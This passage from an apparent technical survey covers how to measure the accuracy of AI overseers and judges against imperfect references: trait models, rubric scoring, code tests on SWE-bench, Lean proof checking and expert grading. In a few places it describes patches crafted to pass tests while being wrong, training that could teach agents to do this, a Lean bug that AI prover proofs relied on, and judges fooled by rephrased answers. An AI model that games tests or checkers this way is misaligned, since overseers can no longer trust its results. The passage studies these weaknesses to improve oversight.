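The quality cancels, so we can compare severities without knowing it. Overseer 1 accepts 12 + 20 = 32 answers that overseer 2 rejects, and overseer 2 accepts 6 + 10 = 16 that overseer 1 rejects. The ratio is 2, so s₂ − s₁ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. For overseers 2 and 3, the counts are 34 and 17, which also give a difference of 0.69. For overseers 1 and 3, they are 44 and 11, which give a difference of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, the sum of the other two, as it should be. With the average severity set to zero, the three severities are −0.69, 0 and 0.69.

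The estimated quality of an answer is then the θ at which the expected number of acceptances equals the actual number. It is −0.75 for answers that one of the three overseers accepted and 0.75 for answers that two accepted. Unanimous answers have no finite estimate, because a higher θ always fits three acceptances better. To get one, researchers usually assume in advance that quality follows a normal distribution.

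This fit cannot show which overseer is best, because the Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally sharp. The table allows a rough check of that assumption. If overseer 1 were sharper than overseer 2, the ratio, which is 2 overall, would be larger among good answers than among poor ones. But it is 2 both among the answers that overseer 3 accepted (12 to 6) and among those it rejected (20 to 10).

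In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) call it unrealistic to assume that real raters are equally consistent. Their model lets sharpness differ between raters and change over a session, as it might with fatigue, and lets a rater's severity depend on the quality of the previous subject. Scoring overseers requires at least a separate sharpness for each one. The two-class model gave the strict and lenient overseers the same J. A trait model of this kind would distinguish them by giving them equal sharpness and opposite thresholds.

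### Sensitivity depends on which answers are in the test

To calculate sensitivity and specificity from a trait model, a developer has to choose a cutoff on the scale above which an answer counts as right, because the cutoff cannot be determined from the data.

Suppose quality follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and the cut is at zero. The overseer perceives quality with some error, so that perceived and true quality have a correlation of 0.8, and it accepts an answer if the perceived quality is above zero. Its sensitivity is

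½ + arcsin(0.8)/π ≈ 0.80,

and by symmetry so is its specificity. These values change with the choice of answers, even though the overseer's eye for quality does not:

| Answers in the test | Share right | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Only those more than one standard deviation from the cut | 50% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Only those within one standard deviation of the cut | 50% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
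| All answers from a better AI system, whose mean quality is 1 | 84% | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Benchmarks that exclude items on which experts disagree probably move the scores from the first row towards the second.

The Rogan–Gladen correction gives a poor estimate for the last row because it assumes that error rates stay the same from one AI system to another. The overseer accepts 79% of the better system's answers, and 84% are actually right. Correcting the 79% with the error rates from the first row gives an estimate of 99%, which is much further from the true share than the uncorrected figure.

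Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a disease defined by a cut on a continuous trait, with 20% of people above the cut. A test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% when the trait followed a single bell curve. These rose to 98% and 99% when the trait had two humps with few people near the cut. They note that sensitivity and specificity stay constant only if the disease is truly two-valued and everyone within each group is equally likely to be misclassified, or if the test is perfect, which is rare.

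In *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods*, Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues (2018) simulated a quick cholesterol test whose measurement error was almost the same in two groups of patients. The test was 95% accurate in a group with widely spread cholesterol levels and 83% accurate in a group whose levels clustered around the cut. They recommend plotting accuracy separately for each range of the true value, which produces a V shape with its lowest point at the cut. For the overseer in the example, accuracy is 50% at the cut, 75% half a standard deviation away, 91% at one standard deviation and 98% at one and a half. Anyone who knows how the quality of another system's answers is spread can use this curve to predict the overseer's accuracy on them, if the overseer perceives their quality equally well.

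### An accuracy measure without a cut

In 2005 the biostatistician Nancy Obuchowski proposed a measure for cases where the gold standard is itself continuous. It is the probability that, given two items of different true quality, the rater gives the better one the higher score. With n items,

A = (1 / n(n − 1)) · Σ ψ(i, j),

where the sum covers all ordered pairs, and ψ is 1 if the rater orders the pair correctly, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. If the true qualities of four answers are 2, 5, 7 and 9, and an overseer gives them 3, 6, 4 and 8, it orders five of the six pairs correctly and scores 0.83. A guesser scores 0.5.

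Obuchowski's measure resembles the area under an ROC curve, which is the probability that a diagnostic test ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. But the ordinary area requires a cutoff between ill and healthy. *Factors That Could Impact on Liver Fibrosis Staging by Transient Elastography* describes a blood test for liver scarring whose area ranged from 0.67 to 0.98 depending on the definition of "advanced". It was lowest when the test had to tell one middle stage from the next. For the same disease, *Obesity Modifies the Performance of Fibrosis Biomarkers in Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease* uses Obuchowski's measure instead, with a penalty for confusing two stages that grows with the distance between them.

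Wang and Chang (2011), in *Evaluating the diagnostic powers of variables and their linear combinations*, instead calculate the ordinary area for every possible cut and average the results. Users can give more weight to the cuts they consider plausible, which could suit a developer who knows roughly, but not exactly, how good an answer has to be.

For the overseer with a correlation of 0.8, Obuchowski's measure is 0.80, the same as the overseer's sensitivity with the cut at zero. The two are equal because comparing two answers means judging whether their difference in quality is above zero, and the perceived and true differences also have a correlation of 0.8.

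Even without a cutoff between right and wrong, an overseer's score depends on the answers in the test. If the spread in their quality were half as wide, more pairs would be close and the same overseer would score 0.69. The overseer also has to give graded scores, because if it only accepted or rejected the original answers, ties would reduce its score to 0.69 as well.

The measure takes the gold standard as free of error, too. If an expert's grades have a correlation of 0.9 with true quality and the expert's errors are independent of the overseer's, the overseer appears to score 0.76 instead of 0.80. Three graders with independent errors allow a correction of the familiar form. If ρ₁ is grader 1's correlation with true quality and r₁₂ is the correlation between graders 1 and 2, then r₁₂ = ρ₁ρ₂, and

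ρ₁² = r₁₂·r₁₃ / r₂₃.

The R package *nonbinROC* computes the measure and also handles ordered grades and unordered categories. Cleveland Clinic's *ROC CONTGS*, a short Fortran program last updated in 2004, computes it too, but its overall figure counts a pair as correct when the test score falls as the truth rises. An overseer whose scores rise with quality would therefore get one minus its real result. The program's optional breakdown by range assumes the opposite direction. The program also counts pairs with equal true values as half right, which pulls the overall figure towards 0.5 when many answers share a grade.

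### Estimating quality from a rubric

Two recent systems apply trait models to rubrics. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) presents the first, Rubric Response Theory, which was developed for training language models. The usual reward for a response is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, so two responses that meet different criteria can get the same reward. Rubric Response Theory instead rewards each response with the θ that best explains its whole pattern of verdicts, given a normal prior on θ. Because every prompt has its own rubric, a neural network predicts each criterion's threshold and sharpness from the criterion's wording. Training updates these predictions as the language model's responses change.

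The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, with eight responses to each prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. Across four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts, it met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than a model trained on point totals. On the harder medical and scientific criteria, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The system can also choose which criteria to check. When it checked half the usual number, the trained model came within 0.1 points of one trained on point totals from the full rubrics.

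Each training setup had only one run, so some of the 1.7 points may be luck. The outcome was the share of criteria met, which doesn't show whether a reader would find the responses better.

A separate test shows which parts of the model matter. The researchers hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. The table gives the probability, averaged over the four sets, that a criterion the response met received a higher prediction than one it failed:

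| Basis of the prediction | Met criterion ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Average of the other verdicts | 69.3% |
| Wording of the criterion only | 74.1% |
| Trait model with equal sharpness | 79.4% |
| Trait model with varying sharpness | 79.5% |

Varying the sharpness added almost nothing, while knowing which criteria are hard helped much more. Difficulty could not help when the comparison was between responses to the same criterion. There, every method that used the other verdicts reached 65.8%, where chance is 50%. A response's results on the rest of its rubric therefore predicted its result on the next criterion only modestly, which is weak support for a single underlying quality.

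The shape of the curve also affects how responses are ranked. When all criteria are equally sharp, the logistic model gives the same θ to any two responses that meet the same number of criteria. Rubric Response Theory uses the cumulative normal curve, which looks almost identical but lets the difficulty of the criteria affect the order. It separated 83.3% of the tied pairs on the medical prompts and 39.3% on the scientific ones. The choice of curve therefore determines which of many tied responses earns more reward, even though few datasets could be used to distinguish the two curves.

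The second system estimates a quality for each AI system under evaluation instead of each answer. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, choose criteria by their information, which for the logistic model is

I(θ) = a²·P·(1 − P),

where P is the probability that a system of quality θ meets the criterion. The standard error of the estimated quality is one over the square root of the total information. For example, 25 criteria with a sharpness of 1, each with a 50% chance of being met, give a standard error of 0.4. A criterion that every system meets, or none does, contributes nothing.

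On financial decision-support tasks, 49 criteria chosen in this way reached a target correlation with the ranking from the full set of criteria, which otherwise took 131. Any fault in the full set's ranking therefore carries over to the shorter list. In all six sets of responses tested, the method preserved the ranking better than choosing criteria at random.

The study's other main result, a rise in agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on a scale where chance agreement is zero, came from a step before the trait model, which contributed little to it. This step removes criteria on which several AI judges often disagree but tolerates some disagreement, whereas an older method kept only criteria on which the judges never disagreed. If three judges each err independently 5% of the time, the older method discards nearly four fifths of good criteria when there are ten systems to judge.

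Chen and colleagues state that their analysis assumes, among other things, one dominant dimension and independent criteria, and they leave refitting dependent criteria to future work. They also note that a small number of systems gives little information about each criterion's sharpness. In that case, the method mostly picks criteria of suitable difficulty.

### A reliability figure that moves with the samples

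*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the graded response model to study AI judges themselves. The study tested seven language models as judges of summaries, dialogues, chat responses and generated images. Each judge scored the same samples under four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. The model gives each version its own sharpness and thresholds but keeps each sample's quality the same across all four, so if a sample's scores change between versions, the wording is responsible.

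They then calculate a reliability,

reliability = (variance of the estimated qualities) / (variance of the estimated qualities + average uncertainty),

and treat values above 0.7 as acceptable. The numerator is the spread of the samples, so the figure partly describes what the judge happened to score. Suppose the estimated qualities have a variance of 0.8 and the average uncertainty, also a variance, is 0.2. The reliability is 0.80. If the same judge scores samples with half the spread, their variance is 0.2, the reliability is 0.50, and the judge fails. KR-20, the internal-consistency coefficient for rubrics, has the same weakness. The figure is still useful for comparing judges on one set of samples.

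A judge can also pass by being consistently wrong. The four versions come from one language model, so the "quality" they share is that model's impression of quality. For example, a judge that rewarded length under all four wordings would look very reliable.

A second phase compares the judge with human raters using the ratio between their ranges of estimated quality and the distance between the two distributions. Neither measure compares scores sample by sample, so a judge that gave exactly the humans' scores to the wrong samples could do perfectly on both. Obuchowski's measure or an ordinary correlation would detect the mismatch.

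### What the scale leaves undecided

The quality scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers have to fix both by convention. Adding 5 to every quality and threshold leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every quality and threshold while halving every sharpness. Schmidt and colleagues make the thresholds average zero and the sharpnesses average one, while Choi and colleagues assume that quality has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Under the second convention, an overseer tested on a narrow range of answers gets a lower sharpness than it would on a wide range. Separate studies are comparable only if they have some answers, raters or criteria in common.

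A more serious problem, for latent classes too, is that the trait is whatever the raters' judgments have in common. Suppose an overseer and two experts all respond equally to accuracy and to polish, which are unrelated in the answers they see. Each rater's perceived quality correlates at 0.6 with accuracy and 0.6 with polish. Any two raters then correlate at 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, and the formula for three graders estimates each one's correlation with "quality" at √0.72 ≈ 0.85. With a cut in the middle of the scale, this implies a sensitivity of 0.82, whereas the sensitivity for accuracy is 0.70. Adding more raters with the same taste for polish wouldn't help, but including some answers of known accuracy would.

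Raters may also disagree about what makes an answer better. In the models above, they differ only in where they draw the line and how sharply. If one expert values completeness and another brevity, they rank the same answers differently, and the model treats the difference as random error. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to check whether labels behave as if there were one shared truth or a separate truth for each annotator. Such a check would make sense before fitting a single scale to experts' grades of open-ended answers.

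Finally, a continuous scale can let strengths make up for a fatal flaw, as a rubric that adds up points can. In Rubric Response Theory, meeting one more criterion always raises the estimated quality. Selecting criteria by how informative they are can make this worse. If 99% of answers avoid recommending aspirin for a child, the criterion that checks for this has P(1 − P) ≈ 0.01, compared with 0.25 for an equally discriminating criterion that half the answers meet. The safety criterion therefore carries about a twenty-fifth of the information, and selecting the most informative criteria would probably drop it. Chen and colleagues deduct points for violations in high-risk tasks, but that only works if the criterion hasn't been dropped. Critical criteria therefore need to be exempt from the selection, and preferably kept off the quality scale and checked separately.

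### Can the data tell a scale from classes?

With three accept-or-reject raters, a continuous scale usually serves no better than right and wrong. A population with just two kinds of answer, 54% with a quality of 1.75 and 46% with a quality of −2.00, exactly fits the table that gave the three severities. Some smooth distributions of quality also fit it exactly, and the estimated severities are the same either way. *A multidimensional latent class Rasch model* (2012) points out that Rasch's theory never required a continuous trait, and that a few classes placed along the scale can be simpler to work with.

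Estimates of accuracy depend on whether the model treats quality as two classes or as a continuous scale, even when both versions fit equally well. In the three-state example, a two-class model and a model with a normally distributed trait both reproduce the verdicts perfectly. The two-class model gives a sensitivity of 0.86. In the continuous model, each rater's perception has a correlation of 0.85 with quality, and splitting quality at its midpoint gives a sensitivity of 0.82.

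A fourth rater helps here only as much as it did before. With 200 answers, we would expect about 27 two-against-two splits if quality is a continuous trait and 23 if answers fall into three kinds. Such a count varies randomly by about four or five, so a difference of four could be chance.

Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, compared two models in a simulation of five medical tests with 300 or 3,000 patients. Both models keep two classes, ill and healthy, so the comparison doesn't show when a continuous scale works better. Their "latent trait" model adds a normally distributed trait that makes results correlate within each class, as severity might. The other model gives every pair of tests its own correlation.

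The trait version performed acceptably on data simulated from it. When the correlations varied widely between pairs of tests, it failed, and sometimes did worse than a model that assumed the tests were independent. It was also less accurate when the tests were in fact independent. With 300 such patients, its error in estimating sensitivity was 9.4 to 10.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the independence model.

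The reason also applies to pure trait models. Five tests have ten pairwise correlations, and a model with a single trait has to reproduce all ten from five numbers, one per test. That works only if everything the tests share comes from one source, so it fails when two of them also share something else, as when two criteria concern the same medicine or two judges are built on the same language model.

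A model can also combine classes with a scale. *Mixture of Latent Trait Analyzers for Model-Based Clustering of Categorical Data* (2013) describes a model in which each class has its own continuous trait. On data from a long-term care survey and U.S. voting records, it fitted much better than models with only classes or only a scale. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) likewise gives each class its own normal distribution on the scale. For open-ended answers, one class could hold those with a disqualifying error, and the other could hold the rest, ranked by quality. Such a model has more unknowns, so it needs more raters or criteria than a typical oversight experiment has. A developer with only a few experts could instead have them check for disqualifying errors first and then grade the answers that pass.

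## What counts as truth for proofs and for code?

A program either does what somebody asked for or doesn't, a proof is either valid or not, and machines can check much of both. Researchers therefore often use tests or a proof checker as the reference standard, as Elasky and colleagues did when they scored judges of code. But each of these methods checks something narrower than whether the answer is right.

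### Tests as a sample of behaviour

Suppose somebody asks an AI system for a function that returns the number of days in February of a given year. The system writes one that returns 29 if the year is divisible by four and 28 otherwise. It passes all four tests, which cover 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028, but it is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

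The program errs on three years in every 400. A program that is wrong on a share q of inputs passes n randomly chosen tests with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ,

so ten random years would miss the mistake 93% of the time and 800 would miss it 0.2% of the time. But testers don't choose inputs at random. Someone who checked every year from 1901 to 2099 would run 199 tests and still find nothing wrong. The number of tests matters less than whether they reach the inputs where a plausible mistake shows up. *From Benchmark Data To Applicable Program Repair* (2025) gives a real case, a function that turns text into numbers. The relevant test checked only the value 4.5, so it accepted a patch that could return nothing but decimals.

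Passing these tests and meeting the specification are therefore different targets. A third target is being fit to merge, meaning that the software's maintainers would accept the change. A February function that gets every century right might still duplicate one the project already has, or be too obscure to maintain. Tests don't detect these problems, so when tests supply the truth, an overseer who rejects such a function for a good reason looks wrong.

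### How many passing programs are wrong

HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short Python problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, which lowered models' pass rates by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. It also found that 11% of HumanEval's own reference solutions were wrong, so anyone who writes new tests by running the reference solution and recording what it returns may record wrong answers as correct.

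On MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that extended tests rejected. Researchers inspected such samples and found that only about half were wrong, so the extended tests had also rejected correct programs.

Most of the recent work concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real Python projects. An AI agent receives a project's code and an issue (a bug report or feature request), and writes a patch to resolve it. The patch must pass the project's existing tests and those its developers added with the official fix. *SWE-ABS* (2026) first added tests for code that a patch affects but the old tests never run. It then generated faulty patches that still passed, and wrote tests to reject them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before.

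Two other projects added tests of their own, *UTBoost* (2025) and *SWE-Proof* (2026), while *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of patch correctness. The percentages look comparable but have different denominators:

| Source | Patches examined | Share found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First study in *What's in a Benchmark?* | All 251 from one agent, passing or not | 12.75% wrong but passing |
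| Second study in *What's in a Benchmark?* | Passing patches from three systems | 7.8% on average |
| *UTBoost* | 584 passing patches on 26 tasks with weak tests | 15.7% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 passing patches | 19.8% |
| *SWE-Proof* | Passing patches, with an auditor searching for differences | 26.8% |

*UTBoost*'s figure covers only tasks whose tests it had already found too weak, so the share among all passing patches must be lower. *SWE-Proof*'s figure is high partly because of how it defines a wrong patch. An AI auditor wrote tests for each patch, and a test counted against the patch if the official fix passed it and the patch failed it. This method catches real errors, but it also catches differences in behavior that the issue didn't specify.

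If a fifth of the patches that pass the tests are wrong, a perfect overseer scored against those tests has an apparent sensitivity of only 80%, while an overseer that just reran the tests would score 100%.

Patches can also be written deliberately to fool the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an attacker allowed repeated attempts found patches known to be incorrect that passed the tests for 28.5% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. With a single attempt, the attacker succeeded on 18.4%. Ordinary agents don't produce such patches at that rate, but training against the tests could teach them to.

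### Tests that reject good programs

Stronger tests can cause the opposite error, rejecting a defensible answer. Suppose a tester adds the year 1500 to the February tests and expects 28 days. A program that uses the Julian calendar for old dates returns 29, as people at the time would have counted. The test rejects this answer even though the request didn't specify a calendar.

*SWE-ABS* ran into this problem. It inspected all 500 tasks before its main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the official fix. It revised or removed those tests. The count of 53 tasks with faulty tests does not measure how often good patches fail.

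*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) comes closer to such a rate. It examined 90 patches for Django, a web framework, that had all passed the original tests. The stronger tests had rejected 60 of them and accepted 30. AI agents and the three researchers reviewed the patches and found that eight of the 60 rejected ones were correct. In seven of those cases, the failing test checked a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function or the text of a message. In the eighth, the test itself was broken. Three of the 30 accepted patches were wrong, each because it failed on an input that the official fix handled and no test covered.

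If those rates held for all 11,041 patches, about 290 of the 2,184 rejections would be mistakes, but about 890 of the patches that survived would be wrong. In total, about 25% of the patches would be wrong, compared with the 19.8% that the tests rejected. These estimates are rough at best, because three in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 27%, and other projects may differ from Django.

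OpenAI has also audited SWE-bench Verified. It picked 138 tasks on which models' results varied between repeated runs, and had experienced engineers review each task at least six times. They found tests that required a particular implementation, and others that checked requirements missing from the issue. As *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out, OpenAI chose troublesome tasks, so the audit shows how the benchmark fails but not how often.

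Asking a model to repair weak tests is risky too. In the attack experiment, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective and rejected even the official fix. So while developers' tests are mostly too lenient, the tests models write to tighten them are often too strict.

A formal specification states mathematically what the program must do for every input, so it avoids sampling. In *SWE-Proof*, agents wrote specifications before their patches. When they used structured English, 27.0 percentage points of their pass rate came from patches that the auditor could still distinguish from the official fix. With formal specifications, the figure was 0.1 points. The standard is again equivalence to the official fix, which may do more than the issue asked or handle some cases badly. A program can also provably meet a specification that is itself flawed, and formal proofs in mathematics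 have the same problem.

### What a proof checker settles

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Its kernel, a small core program, checks each proof against its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish the statement, so nobody has to read the proof. Passing a test suite does not guarantee that a program is correct.

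The guarantee covers only the formal statement. For example, x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is a real number of at least −1. If a translator made x a natural number by mistake, this claim would be trivial, because Lean's natural numbers have no negative values and 2 − 3 evaluates to 0. The kernel would accept a valid one-line proof of the mistranslated claim.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) looked for such faults in five widely used sets of Lean problems. Its automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings across about 10,000 problems. Most are warnings, such as that a formula divides by something that could be zero, and the count includes several versions of the same set, so it does not mean that half the problems are defective. Only 398 findings come with a machine-checkable certificate that something is wrong. Half of these are in ProverBench,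 which declared statements as axioms, so a prover could cite a statement as its own proof.

One problem asked for an inequality and for the cases in which equality holds, but its formal version omitted the second part and so was easier. Another had contradictory hypotheses, from which any conclusion can be proved. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also report that an AI prover called Aristotle solved a formal version of a Paul Erdős problem that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until Aristotle found the trivial proof.

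Other formal statements are false, so nobody can prove them. Two AI provers could solve none of 20 problems with certified faults. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports that the formal and informal versions disagreed for more than half the problems in a popular benchmark. The task was to read a problem in English, translate it into a formal statement and prove it. The best accuracy was 40% on the original benchmark and 70% on a corrected version.

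Software can check some of this. Comparator checks that a proof establishes the intended formal statement and uses only permitted axioms, and the Poincaré project ran it with a second, independent kernel. Such precautions are worthwhile because older versions of Lean had a bug that let a proof appear to succeed without ordinary kernel checking, and at least three proofs from one AI prover relied on it. But Comparator can't compare Lean code with English. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) used an AI auditor for that, asking it to look for subtle errors in the definitions and suggesting that it try special cases. Such auditors raise many false alarms. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the known mismatches between English and Lean, but only 24% of its reports were right.

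In the same way, a model can translate an overseer's written answer into Lean, and the answer counts as right if a prover can prove the result. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline of this kind with a precision of 84.5%, so about 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong. These errors probably come mainly from the translation, since the kernel is unlikely to be at fault. The same study used a Lean check to decide which answers to reward in training, and models trained this way did almost as well as models trained on true answers (an average score of 35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison). A check can apparently be accurate enough for training but too inaccurate to serve as truth about individual items.

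### What the Yang–Mills committee had to judge

At the research frontier, the definitions are often the hardest part to verify. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) provides Lean certificates for nine open conjectures that a model settled. Lean's mathematical library lacks several concepts that such conjectures use, so some claims cannot be stated in Lean in their usual form. According to the study, a file can compile even if its hypothesis is impossible to satisfy or its theorem is weaker than intended.

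OpenAI's proof of October 2026 that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is the most prominent case. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and to prove that it exists is to show that it has a rigorous mathematical definition. After Lean had checked the proof, a committee of five experts examined it. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) says the hard question that remained was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

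The committee compared the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and Douglas and colleagues also checked that the formal version agreed with the informal account. The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak, because it did not establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee then formulated stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

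Lean could not have detected this problem, because a valid proof of a weaker theorem compiles just as well. A more careful reading of the proof would not have revealed it either, since the fault was in the statement. Finding it took people who knew what a physicist means by Yang–Mills theory. They had to judge whether a formal text was equivalent to an idea that physicists had never written down in that form, and much of their work was deciding what would count as a match. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, which matters for publication but not for whether the theorem is true.

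### A true theorem with a bad proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why Lean is a poor reference standard when the item to judge is the written argument. The polynomial above factors as (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a faulty proof of this that factored it as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors were nonnegative. At x = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial equals 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof that used the correct factors.

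Lean's result for the theorem was correct, but an overseer who read the written proof and rejected it would also be correct. That overseer would lose credit if the Lean result were used as the truth about the written proof.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. OpenAI's Lean code for its Navier–Stokes result accompanies a long paper, and Bastounis and colleagues compared the two. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. A second estimate has a different bound and proof in the Lean code. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. The theorem stands because Lean checked it, but someone still has to read and check the paper's own lemmas.

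### Grading written proofs

First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, relies on such readers. In October 2026, thirty experts met to grade five systems' solutions to ten unpublished problems. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), they worked double blind and scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The best system, which coordinates several models, solved nine problems, but a third of its responses received negative average scores for exposition. GPT-6 Astra by itself solved seven, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations.

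The separate scores for proofs serve the same purpose as distinguishing code that meets its specification from code that is fit to merge. A single mark would confuse a false proof with a correct one that is hard to read. First Proof also gave negative marks for wrong solutions, to discourage systems from answering when unsure. If a right solution earns one point and a wrong one loses c points, answering raises a system's expected score only when its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is one half when c is 1.

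Averaging correctness over several graders is more questionable. Suppose a proof has a fatal gap and each of three graders would find it with probability 0.6, independently. A majority rejects the proof 65% of the time, but at least one grader finds the gap 94% of the time. Rejecting every proof that draws an objection would catch more gaps but also reject many sound proofs. If each grader wrongly objects to 10% of sound proofs, again independently, 27% of sound proofs would draw at least one objection. A better procedure is to show each objection to the other graders, have them decide whether it holds, and reject the proof if any objection does.

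Models are cheaper graders, but they seem to make more errors where they are most needed for oversight. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that checked solutions without a reference answer. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weaker system but only 17% of those from a stronger one. It also rejected 49% of the right solutions on the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. Adding models helps less than one would hope, since nine leading judges in another study provided about as much information as two independent ones. Neither result is specific to proofs, so the rates for research mathematics could be better or worse.

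### Why the share of correct steps misleads

A proof can also receive credit step by step. Consider this argument about the same polynomial, p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1:

> p(−1) = 0, p(0) = 1, p(1) = 0 and p(2) = 3. Therefore p(x) ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1.

All four calculations are correct, and so is the conclusion, so someone who checked the five statements separately would give full marks. They would miss the faulty inference at the word "therefore", because the four calculations prove nothing about any other value of x. For example, the polynomial (x − 0.4)(x − 0.6)(x + 2) is also positive at those four points, but it is negative at 0.5.

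Even when graders check the inferences, a high share of correct steps is weak evidence that the whole proof is correct. If each step of a 20-step proof is independently right with probability 0.98, the average share of correct steps is 98%, yet a third of such proofs contain an error. With 100 steps, 87% contain one. Steps after an error can each follow validly from the one before and still depend on the false step.

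Some errors are harmless, such as a wrong remark that nothing else uses or a small gap that a competent reader can fill in a minute. How much an error matters depends on whether the conclusion still follows without the faulty step. An automatic count of errors doesn't show this unless someone has first mapped which steps depend on which. When models score the steps, their scores can also depend on wording. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a system trained to score well with such a model lost 43% of its gain in score when researchers rephrased its answers.

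Human examiners give partial credit differently. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each problem is worth seven marks, and the examiners agree in advance how many marks partial progress will earn. A proof with 19 correct steps and an error in the twentieth might get one or two marks for a useful idea, or six if the error is easy to fix. This is a sensible way to measure progress, but someone still has to decide whether six marks counts as right before the scale can serve as a right-or-wrong standard for overseers.

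### One program and one proof

The February program and the four-point argument have the same flaw of relying on a few sampled values. The table shows how different checks would treat them and which substitute for truth each check provides.

| Item and check | Substitute | Verdict here | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: the four tests | Criteria, all required | Accepts | Accepts programs that fail on untested inputs |
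| Program: same output as a reference program on many inputs | Equivalence judgment | Rejects, if the inputs include 1900 or 2100 | Rejects defensible alternatives |
| Program: proof that it meets a formal specification | Restricted question | Rejects, if the specification has the century rule | Repeats any error in the specification |
| Proof: Lean proof of the theorem | Restricted question | Accepts the theorem, and with it the argument | Accepts bad arguments for true theorems |
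| Proof: same method as a reference proof | Equivalence judgment | Rejects | Rejects other valid methods |
| Proof: share of correct statements | Criteria, added up | Full marks | Accepts proofs with a fatal gap |
| Proof: marks out of seven | Scale of quality | Low mark | Depends on the pass mark |

The checks that accept here do so because they don't cover the flaw. Rerunning the four tests, or checking the same theorem with a second kernel, wouldn't change either verdict. Testing the year 1900 would expose the flaw in the program, and asking a reader why p stays above zero between the sampled points would expose the one in the proof.

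## Can the errors of a substitute be measured and corrected?

Tests, proof checkers, matchers and rubric judges all make mistakes. Researchers can estimate their error rates by having experts label a sample of answers, called a calibration set, and can then adjust the overseer's score accordingly. This works well if the substitute's error rates are the same on the labelled answers as on the rest. If they aren't, the adjustment can enlarge a false difference between two oversight protocols.

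### What experts' labels can reveal

A match rate combines the errors of the overseer, the matcher, and the experts who wrote the references. Comparing the matcher's verdicts with experts' labels on the same answers measures the matcher's errors. This comparison reveals faulty references only if the experts work out each question themselves before labeling the answer.

The experts' own errors carry over into the corrected score. If an overseer is right 70% of the time, and the experts reject 10% of right answers and accept 10% of wrong ones, the experts accept 66% of the overseer's answers. Calibrating against their labels then moves the score toward 66% instead of 70%, however many answers they label. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports that two experts agreed on 89.3% of 84 recordings of AI agents using the web. If both were equally accurate and erred independently, each was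 wrong about 6% of the time.

### From a labelled sample to an interval

Lee and colleagues give a procedure for the simplest case, in which a judge accepts or rejects each answer. Experts label a calibration set, finding m₁ right answers and m₀ wrong ones. The judge marks the same answers, which gives estimates of s and f, the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts. The judge then marks n further answers that the experts have not labeled and accepts a share M of them. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true accuracy as A = (M − f)/J, where J = s − f.

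All three inputs come from samples, so all three add uncertainty. The variance of the estimate is approximately

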